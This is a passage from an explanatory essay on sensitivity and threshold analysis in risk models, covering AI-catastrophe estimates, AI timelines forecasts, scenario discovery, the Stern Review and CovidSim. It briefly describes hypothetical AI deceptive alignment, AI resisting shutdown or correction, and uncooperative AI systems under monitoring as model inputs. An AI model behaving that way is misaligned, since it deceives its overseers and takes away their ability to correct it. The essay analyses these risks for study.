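The mean stays the same only if the premises are independent. Froolow's simulation makes them independent by combining answers from different people, and its mean is about 9.6%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives a mean of about 17.3%. There is a similar gap in the estimates from Carlsmith's nine reviewers. Multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, while averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives 5.6%.

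A commenter on Froolow's essay gave an extreme example. One person puts every premise at 10% and another at 99%, so their overall estimates are about one in a million and 94%. If either of them might be right about AI in general, averaging their overall estimates gives a risk of 47%. Drawing each premise's probability from one or the other at random instead gives a mean of 2.6%.

Froolow's defence was that most of the correlations in the survey were modest, and that an error of about 50% matters little when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That may be true for a typical value of the risk, but keeping each person's answers together is better for estimating the mean, because a few beliefs, such as how quickly AI will improve or how competently governments will respond, probably affect a person's answers about several premises.

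### Adding a race against time

In 2023 Froolow tested another structural assumption. A chain of premises doesn't model when events happen, so it can't represent the possibility that researchers solve alignment before a catastrophe. Froolow built a version in which the outcome depends on which comes first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

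Both versions used the average probability for each step, so the fall comes from the new structure and the dates it uses. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060. About 20% of respondents expected alignment first, and the race includes their answers. A model that used only the medians would always have alignment arriving too late.

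The model assumes that alignment will arrive as a single event that removes the whole risk. Froolow cautions that it probably won't happen that way, so the exact size of the fall means little. Still, one overlooked assumption changed the result by about a third, and nobody could have found it by varying the six probabilities.

The choice of expert has a much larger effect than this. The highest product among Carlsmith's nine reviewers is about two million times the lowest.

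### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie model joins a fault tree, which covers the causes of an unwanted event, to an event tree, which covers its consequences. A risk assessment from June 2026 used one to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The fault tree contains six threats, such as an AI that improves itself or one that resists being shut down. Each threat has a base rate and two or three barriers that might fail:

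P(loss of control) = sum over threats of (base rate × the failure probabilities of its barriers)

For deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them, the base rate is 20% and the barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so this path contributes 2.7 percentage points. When every input is drawn at random from its range, the total across the six paths has a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

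The assessment then varied five groups of inputs, one group at a time. Setting all six base rates to their lowest values cut the risk to 8.2%, and setting them to their highest raised it to 17.9%. Alignment techniques had the next largest effect, shifting the risk by about a tenth in either direction. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each shifted it by about 5% or 6%, and access controls by about 4%.

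The groups contain different numbers of inputs, which partly determines the ranking. The assessment lists all its inputs, so it is possible to recalculate the swings and divide each by the size of its group:

| Group | Inputs | Swing from low to high, percentage points | Swing per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat base rates | 6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Compute controls (not tested in the assessment) | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
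| Alignment techniques | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| International governance | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Access controls | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Access controls rank last among the tested barriers overall but first per input. Compute controls, which limit the computing power available for AI, would have ranked above alignment techniques if the assessment had tested them as a group. In all, the assessment left out nine of the 17 barriers.

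The threats rank highest even per input, partly because their ranges are wider relative to their central values. But no one can study or control the threats as a whole, and no single threat dominates. Their Fussell–Vesely importance, the share of the risk each accounts for, runs from about 12% for locking in bad values to 23% for deceptive alignment.

The swing from 8.2% to 17.9% is also about three times as wide as the model's 90% interval. The simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some threats usually cancel low values for others, while the sensitivity test moves all the threats together. If the base rates are likely to be wrong in the same direction, the published interval is too narrow. If they aren't, the widest bar shows a case that almost never happens. Errors in the same direction are more plausible because the base rates come from the same few reports and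 surveys. If the six base rates rose and fell together in the simulation, the 90% interval would be roughly 9.5% to 16.5%.

The barriers have a similar problem. The same estimate for alignment techniques appears in three of the six paths, but the simulation draws a separate value for each path. Borgonovo, Apostolakis and colleagues found this epistemic dependence in their reactor model, where ignoring shared estimates understated the uncertainty.

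The assessment's agreement with expert estimates, which it presents as reassuring, is weak evidence that the model is right, because some of the model's inputs come from those same estimates. For example, the assessment derives the 18% base rate for power-seeking AI partly from a survey in which the median respondent put the risk of extinction at 5%. The inputs with the widest bars are based partly on earlier estimates of the same risk that the model is supposed to estimate.

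### Models of when powerful AI will arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version was based on time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, in hours of human work.

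The research organisation METR measures these time horizons. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, criticised the AI Futures Model's dependence on them in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa counted 33 parameters in the model and found that one of them could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

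If each doubling takes slightly more or less time than the one before, the difference compounds. Suppose AI needs 15 more doublings and the next one takes six months. The wait is 7.5 years if every doubling takes equally long, about 4 years if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and about 16 years if each takes 10% more.

The size of the effect also depends on the other parameters. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, reported that switching from ever-faster doublings to a steady rate delayed his forecast by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. A steady trend at the faster doubling rate seen since 2024 gave 2030.

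Model structure also affected these forecasts. With median parameters, the AI Futures Model put a similar milestone up to five years later than the group's previous model. Its developers attribute about one year of the delay to new parameter values and another to lower projections of computing power and staff. They attribute the remaining three years to changes in how the model represents research, including a correction for diminishing returns and a separate limit on computing power for experiments.

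### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa's own model, which does not use time horizons, forecasts the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate. This share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. Automation frees human researchers to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which speeds up software progress and leads to more automation. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

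To see which parameters matter, Kwa fixed one at a time at a series of values, drew the others at random, and plotted the median date. This is better than an ordinary one-at-a-time test because it averages over the uncertainty in the other parameters. According to METR, two parameters had large effects:

- Diminishing returns to software research, meaning how much harder each improvement makes the next one. Setting this parameter to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, moves the median date to 2034.
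- The slowness of automation, meaning how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share of tasks from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range runs from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, and the median date reaches 2036 only if the figure is above about 37-fold.

The relative importance of labour and computing power in research had little effect, because both are growing quickly. But the model takes the future growth of staff and computing power as given, and an input that is never varied cannot appear in the ranking, even if it is important. Kwa names a slowdown in that growth as one way progress might stall.

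### The reply from the AI Futures authors

Kwa argued that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research would narrow the forecasts more than time horizons do. If AI automated at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, that rise would already be steep enough to make dates as late as 2049 unlikely on Kwa's curve.

An AI Futures author replied that there was too little evidence about the current speed-up, or its trend, to support such narrow ranges, and that Kwa's model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's output implied. They also agreed that direct measurements could plausibly be the better guide by the end of 2026.

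The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, because of better modelling and evidence.

Kokotajlo also wants the kind of evidence that Kwa favours. When the AI Futures Model came out, he wrote that the speed-up in coding due to AI would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, if the data existed. Once there is a reliable trend, he plans to re-estimate the model's parameters to fit it, and he may rebuild the model around it. Relying more on such measurements would make a forecast less dependent on the disputed parameter for time horizons.

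### Do the models agree on what matters?

Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, on timelines, from 65% to 100% raises the product of his premises only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Making either alignment difficulty or disempowerment certain would raise it to about 13%, because Carlsmith put both at 40%, which leaves them more room to rise.

But an early arrival of AI also leaves less time to solve alignment, which could raise the probabilities of several later premises. In Froolow's race model, the risk is about twice as high if AI arrives in 2024 as in 2070. An analyst who updates only the first premise when timelines change will therefore miss much of the effect.

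Alignment ranks high in both the six-premise model and the bowtie model. The rankings don't mean quite the same thing, because Carlsmith's premise is about how hard alignment is, while the bowtie's inputs are about how often particular techniques fail. The bowtie assessment also used Carlsmith's report as a source for its alignment inputs, so the agreement between the models is weak confirmation that alignment drives the risk estimate.

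The superforecasters differ most from Carlsmith on disempowerment, but the bowtie ranking can't include it because the sensitivity test stopped at the loss of control. It left out the event tree, which covers whether humans could recover afterwards. A reader who saw only the bowtie's tornado chart wouldn't learn that recovery is one of the most disputed questions.

Some inputs are also easier to study than others. Companies can measure how much AI speeds up research by comparing work done with and without it, and can repeat this every few months. Researchers can test alignment techniques on existing systems, although the results may not carry over to more capable ones. Nobody can directly observe whether humans would regain control after a trillion-dollar AI failure until one happens. So the input that explains most of the disagreement may not be the best one to spend research money on.

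Some modellers and reviewers have avoided ranking the inputs. The MTAIR team gave users sliders for the six premises instead of a list of the most important ones. Three of Carlsmith's twelve published reviewers didn't give a usable number for every premise, in some cases because they disagreed with how he had divided up the argument. Anterola and colleagues also left the least certain factors in their model of biological misuse without values. This is a reasonable choice when the inputs are a few people's opinions. An analyst can still publish each person's complete set of answers, so that readers can see which premises divide the experts and whether leaving out one person changes their ranking.

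## Finding the assumptions that would reverse a decision

Suppose the regulator from the first section, who would require a costly control if mean annual harm in example one exceeded $80 million, raises that limit to $100 million. The mean is $86 million, so the regulator would no longer require the control. A 17% rise in any input's median would reverse that decision, and so would a slightly wider range for damage. Raising the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage from 1.5 to 1.6 would push the mean just above $100 million, even with median damage still at $1 million. The 5th to 95th percentile range would widen only from $85,000–$11.8 million to $72,000–$13.9 million, and few experts could say which range is right.

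The input that moves the output most may not be the one most likely to change the decision. Suppose a study could reveal the exact value of one input, with the others still uncertain. The regulator would act if that value were more than 17% above the input's mean:

| Input | The regulator acts if the value is above | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 132 | 29% |
| Attempts per actor | 13.2 | 29% |
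| Chance of success | 2.5% | 28% |
| Damage per success | $3.6 million | 20% |

Damage explains most of the uncertainty but is the least likely of the four to reverse the decision. Its mean is about three times its median, so learning the true value would usually lower the estimate and confirm that the regulator needn't act. (The value of information, a related way to weigh inputs, also counts how much a changed decision would save, which can put damage first again.)

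### Break-even values

Threshold analysis starts from the decision and works back to the inputs. For one input, the steps are:

1. State the options and the rule for choosing between them.
2. Pick an input and leave every other assumption as it is.
3. Find the input's break-even value, at which the preferred option changes. If the model has no simple formula, run it at one value on each side of the switch, try the midpoint, and keep halving the interval. Use the same random draws in every run, so that sampling noise doesn't shift the answer.
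4. Ask the experts which side of the break-even value the truth lies on.

Plotting the output over the input's whole range is also useful, because an output that rises and then falls can cross the limit twice.

A break-even value is informative when experts can agree which side of it the truth lies on. In example one, the break-even medians are 117 actors, 11.7 attempts, a 2.3% chance of success and $1.17 million of damage. These aren't much help, because an expert whose range for the number of actors runs from 44 to 228 can't say whether the median should be 100 or 120. If the limit were $1 billion, the break-even median would be about 1,170 actors, and experts who disagree about whether there are 60 actors or 200 could still agree that there are fewer than 1,170.

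With two inputs, the break-even value becomes a boundary line. Mean harm in example one reaches $100 million when the median number of actors times the median damage equals about $117 million:

| Median number of actors | Break-even median damage |
|---|---|
| 50 | $2.33 million |
| 100 | $1.17 million |
| 150 | $0.78 million |
| 200 | $0.58 million |

The line shows combinations of changes that testing each input separately would miss. A 10% rise in actors or damage alone doesn't push the mean past the limit, but a 10% rise in both raises the mean by 21%, which does. An analyst can plot each expert's pair of estimates against the line. If every pair falls on the same side, the estimates all lead to the same decision, even if the experts disagree about both inputs.

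### How much risk of extinction would a planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate break-even values for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for humanity. Without an AI takeover of key decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows much faster if the AI shares human goals, but humanity dies out immediately if it doesn't. If p is the probability of that misalignment, the planner is indifferent when

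(1 − p) × welfare with aligned AI = welfare without a takeover

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare in any year has an upper limit. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the break-even probabilities are:

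| Growth after a takeover | Risk aversion 0.7 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 40% | 9% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | Any below 100% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | Any below 100% | 35% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | Any below 100% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | Any below 100% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

"Any below 100%" appears where the welfare from aligned AI is infinite, so that any chance of it outweighs extinction.

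Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and growth of 30%, which give a break-even probability of misalignment of 0.28%. Raising growth from 5% to 40% at that coefficient less than triples the break-even probability, whereas lowering the coefficient from 1.5 to 1 at 30% growth multiplies it by about 160. Solving the same equation for the coefficient gives the point at which the decision reverses. Someone who puts the probability of misalignment at 10% should favour the gamble only if their coefficient is below about 1.16, and someone who puts it at 1% only if theirs is below about 1.38.

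Forecasters' disagreement about the risk affects the decision more at a coefficient of 1 than at 1.5. Growiec and Prettner list nine published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, from below 0.01% to above 95%. At a coefficient of 1.5, the break-even probability is 0.28%, and eight of the nine estimates exceed it. At a coefficient of 1, the break-even probability is 45%, and the estimates split four to five around it. The comparison is rough because the estimates account for the chance that transformative AI never arrives, while the break-even value assumes a takeover.

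The tables also hold fixed an important input, the ratio of today's consumption to bare subsistence, which is the level at which the model sets welfare to zero. The published results imply a ratio of about 47,000. At a coefficient of 1.5, people that rich already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing. If the ratio were 100, the same equation would give a break-even probability of about 6% instead of 0.28%. Only one of the nine forecasts, the 0.38% attributed to superforecasters, would move from above the break-even probability to below it, so the preferred conclusion mostly holds. But the 0.28% figure is much less certain than its two significant digits suggest.

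A second kind of failure turns the break-even value into a line. An AI might start out aligned but resist correction when its goals turn out to be wrong, and so cause extinction 50 years later. If q is the probability of this, the boundary at the preferred settings is approximately

p + 0.22q = 0.28%

The weight is 0.22 because discounting at 3% a year for 50 years leaves 22% of the original value. The planner could therefore accept a delayed risk of about 1.2% if the immediate risk were close to zero, but only about 0.8% if it were 0.1%.

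### Four ways under a 10% line

EleutherAI, a research group, published a model in 2026 of whether the AI systems that help build later AI systems will cooperate with human oversight. In its central case, uncooperative systems end up doing about 25% of this work, well above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Any one of these changes would bring the share below 10%:

| Parameter | Change needed |
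|---|---|
| Rate at which cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones | About half the central estimate |
| Rate at which uncooperative systems reproduce their own traits, relative to cooperative ones | Below 0.7, instead of 1 |
| Monitoring for misbehaviour | About 3 times as much |
| Rate of fixing known misbehaviour | About 6 times as fast |

Each figure assumes that the other parameters stay at their central values. Smaller changes to several parameters at once might also reverse the decision, but a boundary line can't show four parameters together, and larger models have dozens.

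### Scenario discovery

When a model has many uncertain inputs, a computer can search for the combinations that would make a policy fail. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, sets out the standard approach, called scenario discovery. The analyst samples many possible futures, runs the model on each, and marks those in which the policy fails. The analyst then looks for a simple description of the failures, usually a "box", a set of limits such as "demand above one level and rainfall below another".

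Scenario discovery is one step in robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation for decisions where people can't agree on probabilities. Lempert (2020) contrasts robust decision making with traditional risk management, which begins by getting everyone to agree on assumptions and works well when uncertainty is limited. Robust decision making begins with a policy and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. As *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes it, analysts then modify the policy to address its weaknesses, compare the alternatives, and repeat the steps until they have a policy that performs acceptably across many futures.

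Planners have long used scenarios, usually written by experts. Lempert lists bias, ambiguity and a weak connection to the decision among the drawbacks of this approach. In scenario discovery, the scenarios come from the model runs. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes them as sets of future states in which proposed policies fail to meet their goals.

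### How PRIM finds a box

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It is "patient" because it removes only a few futures at a time:

1. Start with a box that contains every sampled future.
2. For each input, try cutting off the futures with the lowest values, typically 5% of those in the box. Then try the same at the high end.
3. Make the one cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box.
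4. Repeat until the box holds too few futures to be useful.
5. Choose a box from the resulting series. If many failures lie outside it, remove the futures it contains and search the rest for another box.

The choice in the last step depends mainly on two scores. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. A good box scores high on both and limits only a few inputs, so people can understand it.

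In example one, suppose that leaving attacks uncontrolled counts as a failure in any future where annual harm exceeds $100 million. About 17.3% of futures are failures. Cutting off the lowest 5% of values for damage raises this to 18.2%, compared with 17.9% for actors or attempts and 17.8% for the chance of success, so PRIM cuts damage. The first 20 or so cuts all fall on low values of damage, before PRIM starts to trim the other inputs as well. Boxes that limit damage alone show how coverage and density trade off:

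| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Damage above $1 million | 99% | 34% |
| Damage above $3 million | 82% | 61% |
| Damage above $5 million | 63% | 77% |
| Damage above $10 million | 33% | 92% |

The box at $3 million is a reasonable compromise. It contains most of the failures, and 61% of the futures in it are failures. The other 39% have few attackers, few attempts or a low chance of success.

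The main alternative to PRIM is the Classification and Regression Tree (CART), which repeatedly splits the futures in two to separate failures from successes. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density, but it can produce so many regions that nobody can interpret the result. Studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy.

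### Planning for the Colorado River

One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, where the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states wanted to know how future supply and demand could cause their water plans to fail. Lempert (2016) summarises the analysis, which a RAND team published in 2013. The team used the client's existing hydrological model to test adaptive strategies against 24,000 possible futures. Under these strategies, managers would act, monitor conditions and respond to what they found. The team scored the strategies on 26 measures of water supply, energy, recreation, the economy and the environment. It then used scenario discovery to identify the conditions in which they did badly, and used the results to suggest combinations of responses that would work in a wide range of futures.

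Federal planners have since adopted the approach for the river, which about 40 million people depend on for water. In a January 2026 draft environmental impact statement on how to operate Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the Bureau of Reclamation chose methods of this kind over conventional risk-based analysis, partly because decisions based on a risk analysis can be needlessly expensive or austere if the future turns out better than the analysis assumed. ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams* reports that the draft compares options by how often reservoir levels stay above set thresholds. The Bureau published its *Final Environmental Impact Statement Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* in July 2026.

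### Unstable boxes and arbitrary ranges

PRIM makes the best available cut at each step, but two cuts can be almost equally good. In example one, actors and attempts have identical distributions and effects, so which one PRIM trims first depends on chance. A second sample of futures could produce a box with different limits, or limits on different inputs, so a reader may mistake a result of random sampling for a real finding about the world.

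The remedy is to run the search on many resamples of the same futures and trust only the limits that keep appearing. *REDS* (2019) uses PRIM with this kind of resampling, called bagging, as a benchmark. If failures are too sparse for a stable result, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* suggests active learning, in which the computer chooses new model runs where more data would help most.

Boxes also fit some failures badly because their sides are always parallel to the axes. In example one, the failure boundary slopes, since more actors can make up for less damage and vice versa. *REDS* describes a variant that first rotates the axes with principal component analysis, so that the box can follow a slope. The rotated box may fit better, but its limits apply to combinations of inputs, such as a weighted sum of log actors and log damage, which are hard to describe as a scenario.

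The most serious weakness is that coverage and density depend on the ranges the analyst samples. If every value for the number of actors in example one were twice as high, the density of the box at $3 million would rise from 61% to 84%, and its coverage would fall from 82% to 66%, even though beliefs about damage hadn't changed. The share of futures in which a reservoir stays above a threshold also depends on the sampled ranges. Many analysts sample widely because they don't know the probabilities, so they shouldn't present these shares as probabilities.

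Defenders of the method can reply that its purpose is to find where a policy fails, and that people can argue about how likely those conditions are once they know what they are. This is a good reply if the ranges are wide enough to include the failures, since the search can't find a failure that nobody sampled. It also leads back to a break-even value. In example one, mean harm is about $288 million a year when damage is above $3 million and about $25 million when it isn't. The overall mean therefore reaches the $100 million limit when the probability of being in the box is about 29%:

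0.29 × $288 million + 0.71 × $25 million ≈ $100 million

The current estimate of the probability that a successful attack costs more than $3 million is 23%. Instead of asking experts for a full distribution, the regulator can now ask only whether this probability is above 29%. Here the two figures are too close for a confident answer, but in another model they might be further apart.

Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, found 16 software tools and 28 guides, games and other resources, but report that practical use of these methods remains limited. The material is weighted towards water planning and has few detailed instructions for particular methods, and the tools still do not handle large problems well. Without specialised tools, an analyst can at least use a spreadsheet to calculate break-even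 values for each input, and for the two or three pairs of inputs most likely to change together.

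## Auditing a sensitivity analysis in a policy dispute

So far, the analyst in example one has had no stake in the answer. Suppose instead that the analyst is hired by a company that would have to pay for the costly control, and that the regulator's limit is again $80 million, just below the mean of $86 million. The analyst can make it look like a robust conclusion that the mean is below the limit, without making any arithmetic errors.

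The simplest way is to narrow a range. If the analyst gives damage per success a 5th to 95th percentile range of $440,000 to $2.3 million, the same relative width as the range for actors, mean harm drops to about $32 million. In a one-at-a-time test, fixing any one input at its 95th percentile then raises mean harm to $63 million at most, so the company can claim that no plausible change in any input would justify the control.

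An untested structural assumption is harder to spot because it never appears on the chart. Example one assumes that its inputs are independent. If the logarithms of damage and the chance of success instead have a correlation of 0.6, as in the section on Shapley effects, mean harm is $123 million. Varying the four inputs over their ranges would not reveal this effect.

The analyst can also choose an output that barely changes. Raising the standard deviation of log damage from 1.5 to 2 increases mean harm to $206 million but leaves the median at $20 million. An analyst who reported only the median could truthfully say that wider uncertainty about damage makes no difference to it.

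### Seven rules

Sensitivity auditing examines the framing, interests and hidden assumptions behind a model as well as its numerical inputs. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012; published in a journal in 2013) proposed seven rules for auditing models that inform policy. The title comes from an Alessandro Manzoni novel in which a young man protests at a priest who is trying to confuse him with Latin. The tests below are one way to apply the rules.

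| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Check for rhetorical use of the model | What result would have changed the recommendation? If none would, the model is decoration. |
| 2. Hunt for assumptions | Can the modellers list every assumption, including those inside figures borrowed from other fields? |
| 3. Detect garbage in, garbage out | Is any range narrower or wider than the evidence supports? |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the modellers publish the weakest point themselves, or did a critic find it? |
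| 5. Aim for transparency | Can an outsider rerun the model and get the same figures? |
| 6. Do the right sums | Do the people affected agree that this is the right question? |
| 7. Focus the analysis | Did the analyst vary all the uncertain inputs together, for the one output that answers the question? |

A Dutch estimate of the harm from power lines shows why the second rule extends to borrowed figures. A government institute calculated that overhead lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, on top of about 110. Auditors found 35 assumptions behind that figure and reviewed them in a workshop that included the institute's own experts. They ranked the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia at all as the most influential. The most problematic assumptions lay in risk figures the institute had taken from epidemiology. The auditors also graded each assumption's "pedigree",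 the quality of the evidence behind it, and the assumptions with the most expected influence tended to have the weakest pedigree. An audit with little time should start with assumptions that have both high expected influence and weak pedigree.

For the sixth rule, Saltelli and colleagues cite the safety model for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had 286 sub-models. The modellers assumed that water seeps through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found an isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably moving through cracks. Even a careful sensitivity analysis would have missed this if it varied the rate only within the original range.

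Official adoption has been limited. According to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, the European Commission's guidance on impact assessment recommends the seven-point checklist. Saltelli's conference slides describe sensitivity auditing only as "also acknowledged" in the guidance, alongside six steps for a global sensitivity analysis. Two of those steps, choosing the inputs and setting their distributions, involve outside participants. The Dutch environmental assessment agency uses pedigree grading in its guidance on uncertainty. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on models calls for methods that vary all the inputs together, which covers only part of the seventh rule. In *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017), Saltelli suggests that journals and regulators could demand proof of an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis,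 and concedes that not every rule applies to every model.

### What published analyses do

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, which appeared in its final form in 2019, is the main evidence on everyday practice. Saltelli and seven co-authors searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields, read 324 papers and kept 280. For each one they recorded whether the inputs moved one at a time or together, whether the paper was mainly about a method or a model, and whether the model was linear. (In a linear model, one-at-a-time tests are adequate.)

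They found that 34% of the papers varied inputs one at a time, 41% used global methods, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. The abstract gives a higher figure, 42%, for papers that failed to explore the inputs properly. That figure matches the field-by-field counts, which leave out unclear cases and count a paper once for every field it belongs to. More than 70% of papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

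The preprint of *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* explains that the number of flawed papers depends on how one treats the unclear cases. In 57 papers, researchers varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, the method or the model was unclear.

| Treatment of the 125 unclear papers | Share flawed |
|---|---|
| Count them as sound | 57 ÷ 280 = 20% |
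| Leave them out | 57 ÷ 155 = 37% |
| Count them as flawed | 182 ÷ 280 = 65% |

The lowest figure is the safest to quote, and it is still large for highly cited papers that other researchers copy. But "false" in the title is too strong, because the reviewers judged methods without redoing the analyses, and a one-at-a-time test can still give the right ranking. The much higher failure rate of 96% mentioned earlier came from a keyword search for named global methods, which misses simple ones such as scatter plots.

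### The Stern Review and the discount rate

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reported to the British government that cutting emissions now would cost much less than living with climate change later. Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, identified the crucial parameter as the pure rate of time preference, which is how much less a benefit counts simply because it comes later. Stern set it at 0.1% a year, to allow only for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. At that rate, welfare 200 years from now counts for 82% as much as welfare today, compared with 5% at a rate of 1.5% a year.

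Stern's team published tests of this rate and several other assumptions. In 2010 Saltelli and d'Hombres responded with *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*. As Saltelli and colleagues summarise it, the paper criticised both Stern and his opponents for failing to vary their assumptions together in a rigorous design, and for taking highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value in calculations that ran for two centuries. Each side therefore seemed to be using a model to support a position it already held.

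Other economists attacked the value of the rate itself. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) argued that a rate near zero discriminates against people alive today, and tested how far the Review's conclusions depended on it. Hourcade, Ambrosi and Dumas (2012), in *Beyond the Stern Review*, thought the debate had focused on a few ethical parameters and neglected other determinants of the damage. Dietz and Stern had already answered the critics in a 2008 paper, which the British Ecological Society announced in *Stern Responds to Climate Change Critics*. Stern's general defence was that the case for action rests on the scale of the risks and on duties to future generations, not on a single run of one model.

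That defence is reasonable, but it implies that the headline figures couldn't settle the matter. Saltelli and d'Hombres were right that neither side had shown its result to be robust. But their criticism isn't an argument for waiting, because wide uncertainty can raise expected harm, as uncertainty about damage does in example one.

The dispute also raises a problem with the seventh rule. Saltelli and colleagues would include different scenarios as inputs in one analysis instead of reporting each separately. This works for facts that nobody knows yet. But the rate of time preference is largely an ethical choice, and someone who has already made that choice would learn little from being told that it "explains 60% of the variance". It is better to report results at several rates, varying all the factual inputs together at each one.

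### CovidSim

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates the spread of a virus among individuals in homes, schools and workplaces. In March 2020 it helped shift British policy towards suppressing COVID-19. Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of the model in 2021. Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reports that half of the variation in the results came from three of the model's 940 input parameters. These were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before an infected person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

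The finding is narrower than the figure of 940 parameters suggests. With advice from Imperial's modellers, the team varied 60 parameters in exploratory runs and 19 in the final analysis. The others stayed fixed, in many cases because the model didn't use them for COVID-19. The final analysis used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. The three most influential parameters explained about 50% of the variance in deaths in one scenario and 67% in the other. Interactions between parameters explained no more than 10% to 20%.

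The model also magnified uncertainty. Relative to their means, predicted deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs did on average in the first scenario, and twice as much in the second. In the first, the mean prediction was almost double the roughly 9,000 deaths predicted with Imperial's chosen settings, and the upper tail reached five or six times Imperial's figure. Still, neither distribution captured the actual British death toll well. Each scenario fixed the number of people one case would infect without controls and the number of intensive care admissions that would trigger a lockdown, and the results were very sensitive to both.

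In the second scenario, Imperial's settings gave 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs gave the same number in under 200 days. A minister shown a single line on a graph would not have seen this range. According to Medical Xpress, government policy can influence two of the three leading parameters, isolation and distancing. Their high ranking can therefore guide policy, such as getting infected people to isolate sooner, as well as research.

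The study doesn't show that the policy advice was wrong. Imperial mainly argued that Britain would need several measures at once, and it hadn't promised an accurate death count. The ranking of policies mattered more to the government's decision than the exact number of deaths, but the sensitivity analysis couldn't show whether uncertain inputs would change that ranking, because both of its scenarios used the same four measures.

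### The AI 2027 timeline model

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job far faster and more cheaply than a person. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

One part of the model extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, from a starting value of 15 minutes. In the version that titotal criticised most, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave this version a probability of about 40%. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the total time for any number of doublings, even an infinite number, can't exceed

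4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The effect is clear if we calculate how long AI would take to reach a horizon of ten years, the threshold that one of the forecasters used (counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the model's other adjustments):

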